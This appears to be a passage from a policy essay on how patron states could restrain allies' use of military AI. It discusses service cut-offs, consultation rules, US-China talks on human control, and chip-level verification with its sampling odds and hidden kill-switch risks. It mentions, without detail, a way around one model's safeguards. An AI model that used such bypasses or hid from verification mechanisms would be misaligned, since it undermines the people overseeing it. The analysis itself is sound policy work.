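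Microsoft acted much more slowly. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on a vast scale in Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its other business with the ministry continued. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first report.

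Microsoft said that it had not looked at its customer's files. It learned what the unit was doing from the journalists and its own business records. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy would struggle to notice that one of them is planning an attack. Companies also have their own reasons for acting. Musk worried about a wider war, and Microsoft faced employee protests on its campus. A patron therefore cannot promise a rival that a private company will withhold a service, or promise a partner that the company will keep providing it.

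### Two models withdrawn in an evening

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could make a company cut off its customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the AI company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to disable both models for everyone, which it had done by late that evening. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its export controls, which usually govern the sale of goods such as chips and weapons.

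The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and no ally had provoked the order. But the episode suggests how a cut-off aimed at an ally might go. Some "trusted" American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before Washington lifted the controls on both models, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models and to report malicious activity.

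An order like this would stop a strike only if the partner's planners were using a hosted model and could not manage without it. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout, and officers could finish a target list by hand. If the plan was already complete, they would no longer need the model.

A hosted model might instead give a patron some warning of a strike. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse. Records of that kind could reveal planning before any aircraft moved, so a careful military would keep its war plans off a foreign company's computers.

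Chip controls take far longer to have an effect, because a company that loses access to chips may struggle to train its next model, but its existing models will keep working. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions target a rival, but they also limit what data-centre owners in friendly countries can do with American chips.

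| Case | Who could cut off the supply | How fast | Could it stop one strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATACMS reviews, 2025 | US government | Before each launch | Yes, if the strike needed that missile |
| Intelligence pause, March 2025 | US government | Within days of the quarrel | Only if the strike needed American targeting |
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | SpaceX | At once | Yes, and it did |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Microsoft | Seven weeks after the first report | No |
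| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | US government, through the company | Hours | Only if planners had no substitute |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | US government | Months or longer | No |

Missiles and satellite links gave patrons the most control because Ukraine needed them during the attack. But a military uses AI mostly before an attack, to train models and choose targets.

A patron could design military AI that partners can use only if the patron consents at the time. Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted its nuclear bombs in Europe with coded locks, so that allied aircrews cannot arm them without American codes. It could similarly supply targeting software that stops working unless Washington renews the licence every day. The partner would have to trust Washington not to let the licence lapse during a war, and an enemy that broke into the renewal system could disable the partner's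 software.

Slower cut-offs can bring a strike forward because they give the partner a closing window in which to attack, the usual motive for preventive war. Suppose that striking today is worth 10 to a partner, while waiting is worth 12 because it could still strike later. The patron then stops sharing intelligence, so the partner's target list will be useless in a month. Without the option of a later strike, waiting is worth only 6, and the partner does better to attack at once.

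### Home-made drones and downloaded models

Ukraine responded to American limits by building weapons it could use without American permission. It now makes drones that fly more than 1,000 kilometres, and in August 2025 it unveiled its own long-range cruise missile, the Flamingo. Some of its AI runs on the drones themselves, as in Operation Spiderweb, where software took over when operators lost the signal. Cutting the link to such a drone may come too late to stop its attack.

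Partners can also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. No government can recall the copies. Critics of the June order, cited in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), argued that it gave Chinese developers of such models time to catch up. A partner that ran a Chinese model on its own computers would avoid both US and Chinese control, though it would need to check the model for hidden flaws.

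Britain is already worried about American control. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, a committee of MPs discussing public services, not the armed forces, called reliance on a few American suppliers a "clear vulnerability", according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). By July, a committee report had cited the recent American restrictions as an example of how a foreign power could remove access to important technology, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

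Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe the same fear in defence policy, with "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster, but expect Britain to keep relying on American technology. The British government has planned for both the risk and the continued reliance. In August Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. In September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, and it plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Tinline (2026), in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that Britain can develop its own defence AI without giving up its autonomy or the alliance.

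A patron therefore loses some of its leverage when it cuts a partner off. Suppose that American AI is worth 20 to a partner and a strike would be worth 15. The threat of a cut-off is enough to prevent the strike. But once the partner has been cut off, it finds substitutes that provide half the benefit. It would then lose only 10 if it were cut off again, so the same threat fails. A patron that never cuts anybody off may keep its leverage for longer, but partners may stop believing that it would ever do so.

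### Rules agreed before a crisis

Allies already have many rules about consulting each other, but governments wrote them with troops and aircraft in mind. NATO members have promised to consult when one of them feels threatened. Under notes exchanged in 1960, the United States must consult Japan before using its bases there for combat operations elsewhere, which gives the partner a say in the patron's attacks. South Korean and American officers plan together in a combined headquarters. Israel had an unwritten understanding with Washington about covert operations, but it gave less than two hours' notice of the one at Natanz in 2021.

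No published agreement requires a partner to tell its patron before it lets an autonomous weapon fire without human approval or starts an AI-run cyber-attack, and rules for those cases are still only ideas.

The simplest control would be a duty to consult the patron before changing what an autonomous weapon may do without a human. Such changes usually happen in peacetime, when neither government is in a hurry. Any rule on advance notice should require it while ministers can still reverse the decision. A month's notice of a software update would give the patron a chance to object, but an hour's notice of a cyberattack using existing access to the enemy's network would give it very little. Partners dislike such promises, and in 2012 Ehud Barak would not guarantee the Americans even 24 hours' notice. A patron would probably have to offer something in return, such as better AI models or more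 intelligence.

Liaison officers might learn more than formal notices reveal. The Americans in Wiesbaden helped choose targets, so they knew about many Ukrainian strikes well in advance. They did not learn about Spiderweb, because Ukraine's security service planned it elsewhere. An officer attached to an AI-assisted headquarters would also need to see how the software ranks targets and what it may do if communications fail, which is more than most allies show each other now.

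Joint approval would give a patron the most control. The 1954 notes with Taiwan covered almost any use of force, but few partners would accept that today. Partners might more readily agree to seek approval for a shorter list of actions, such as attacks on nuclear command networks or on the data centres where a rival trains its most advanced models. Patrons might hesitate too, because approving an attack would remove the deniability that Trump had after Spiderweb.

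### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Rival patrons can also make promises to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Their statement covered only nuclear weapons and only their two countries.

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' descriptions, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In mid-November it was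 still unclear what would count as an incident or who would respond on each side, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how a government whose AI agents were found inside the other's infrastructure would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reached an understanding on human control of military AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". China's state news agency reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance,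 and they have not settled which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

None of these commitments mentions allies or clients. Even if they applied to Israel or South Korea, a first strike ordered by a prime minister or president would comply with all of them, however much AI was used to plan it. Humans made every decision to strike first described in the earlier sections. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee good judgement. Cole and Wilkinson describe reports that an AI system chose a school in Iran as a target in the 2026 war, apparently from old data, and that the people overseeing the American strike missed the mistake.

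A rule on human control would do more to prevent a war that nobody ordered. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyber-attacks on the other side's nuclear command networks or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggests explicit red lines around nuclear systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

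The two patrons could extend such red lines to their partners, with Washington promising to hold Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to them and Beijing promising the same for North Korea. They could then use the new channel to send messages like the one Harriman gave the Soviet ambassador in 1962, that the United States would not support an attack by Chiang. After a cyber-attack, though, the patron would first have to find out whether its partner was responsible, and it might have only minutes to do so.

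### The summits and the UN talks

Commitments among larger groups of countries are even weaker. At a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. The principles are not legally binding, and neither the United States nor China signed them, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest document at an earlier summit.

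Britain, South Korea and Ukraine signed in 2026, so three US partners have accepted principles that the United States has not. Washington would therefore be in a weak position to cite those principles when asking Seoul to keep more human judgement in Kill Chain.

The United States and Israel were on the same side at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks work by consensus, so one government can block a decision. On 21 November 2026 the participants settled for two years of work on an "instrument" whose legal force they will decide later. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this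 a significant achievement. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

So no international commitment yet binds a partner to hold back military AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons would regulate how weapons choose their targets, which has little bearing on who attacks first. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the outlook is better where AI and nuclear weapons overlap, because alarm about AI has kept some cooperation going while older arms control has collapsed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor.

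### Checking an ally's software

Any of these rules would need a way to check compliance, and inspections reveal secrets as well as violations. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts from the test-ban talks of 1963. Underground nuclear tests could look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so negotiators argued over inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

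Daley applies the lesson to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare any AI training run above a certain size. Data centres are visible, and their owners could hand over tamper-proof records of how they had used their chips. But records detailed enough to reassure a rival may also reveal how a laboratory works, and less detailed records leave doubts. Software that extracts more evidence of cheating from the records also extracts more secrets, so better analysis would not solve this problem.

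Some secrets can stay inside the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", propose fitting AI chips with a small extra processor that could report or limit what they do. Inspectors would test a random sample to make sure that nobody had tampered with them. If they test a fraction p of all chips and a cheat has altered n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

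1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one chip in a thousand is tested, the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 63 per cent when there are 1,000 of them and 95 per cent when there are 3,000, but only about 10 per cent when there are 100. The method is therefore good at catching a government that secretly trains a large model, but much less useful against one that runs a finished model on a few machines. Aarne and Petrie also warn that stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised chip. A patron trying to prevent a first strike would mostly want to know how its partner was using finished models.

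The proposal also raises the British fear of a kill switch. Aarne and Petrie point out that if one group of countries designed the extra processor for another, the first group could hide a flaw in it that let them restrict the second group's chips. They suggest giving each chip two of these processors, one from each side, and requiring both to agree. This might raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Allies could use the same arrangement, which would let a patron check some uses without being able to shut down its partner's chips on its own.

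A patron can usually ask an ally for more access than a rival. But Israel would have reason to refuse, because American assessments of its strike preparations have leaked to a pro-Iranian channel. Software also changes quickly, so an inspector who approves a weapon's targeting rules needs some way of knowing that the same version is running the next day.

### Could a patron vouch for itself and its partner?

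A rival may also fear what the patron will do with its own AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use "restraint" to mean the limits a state places on itself, and they aim to make preventive war against the United States less likely.

They describe two ways to make such a promise believable. One is a costly signal, such as a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. The other is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to break its word. Their options include diplomacy, specifications that require models to respect other countries' sovereignty, hardware that prevents certain capabilities, and changes to war powers and to the government's internal procedures for using AI. They call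 some ideas speculative, such as systems that degrade automatically.

Patell and Guest admit that the promise would be hard to believe if everyone knew the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. The embarrassment of breaking it might be trivial compared with the gains, so an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it later. A well-meaning government might also change its mind once it had the power, or lose an election.

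Uncertainty makes the task easier because American promises can prevent a war without being completely convincing. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give any country such dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the country to get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. Together these give a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the rival would lose 1,000 in the disaster and 80 in a preventive war, war looks better than waiting, which has an expected loss of 100. If American promises lower the last estimate from 40 to 30 per cent, the expected loss from waiting falls to 75 and the rival does better to wait.

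A patron's assurance about its partner is harder to believe than one about its own conduct, because the rival has to trust both the patron's intentions and its control over another government, and either government could change. A public promise would give the patron a stronger reason to watch its partner, but it would also let the partner embarrass the patron by attacking.

Withholding equipment can both restrain a partner and reassure its enemy. In 1962 Washington refused Chiang Kai-shek the landing ships he needed to invade the mainland, and Beijing could have counted any that arrived. Beijing would have no similar way to check whether Washington had given Taiwan copies of an AI model.
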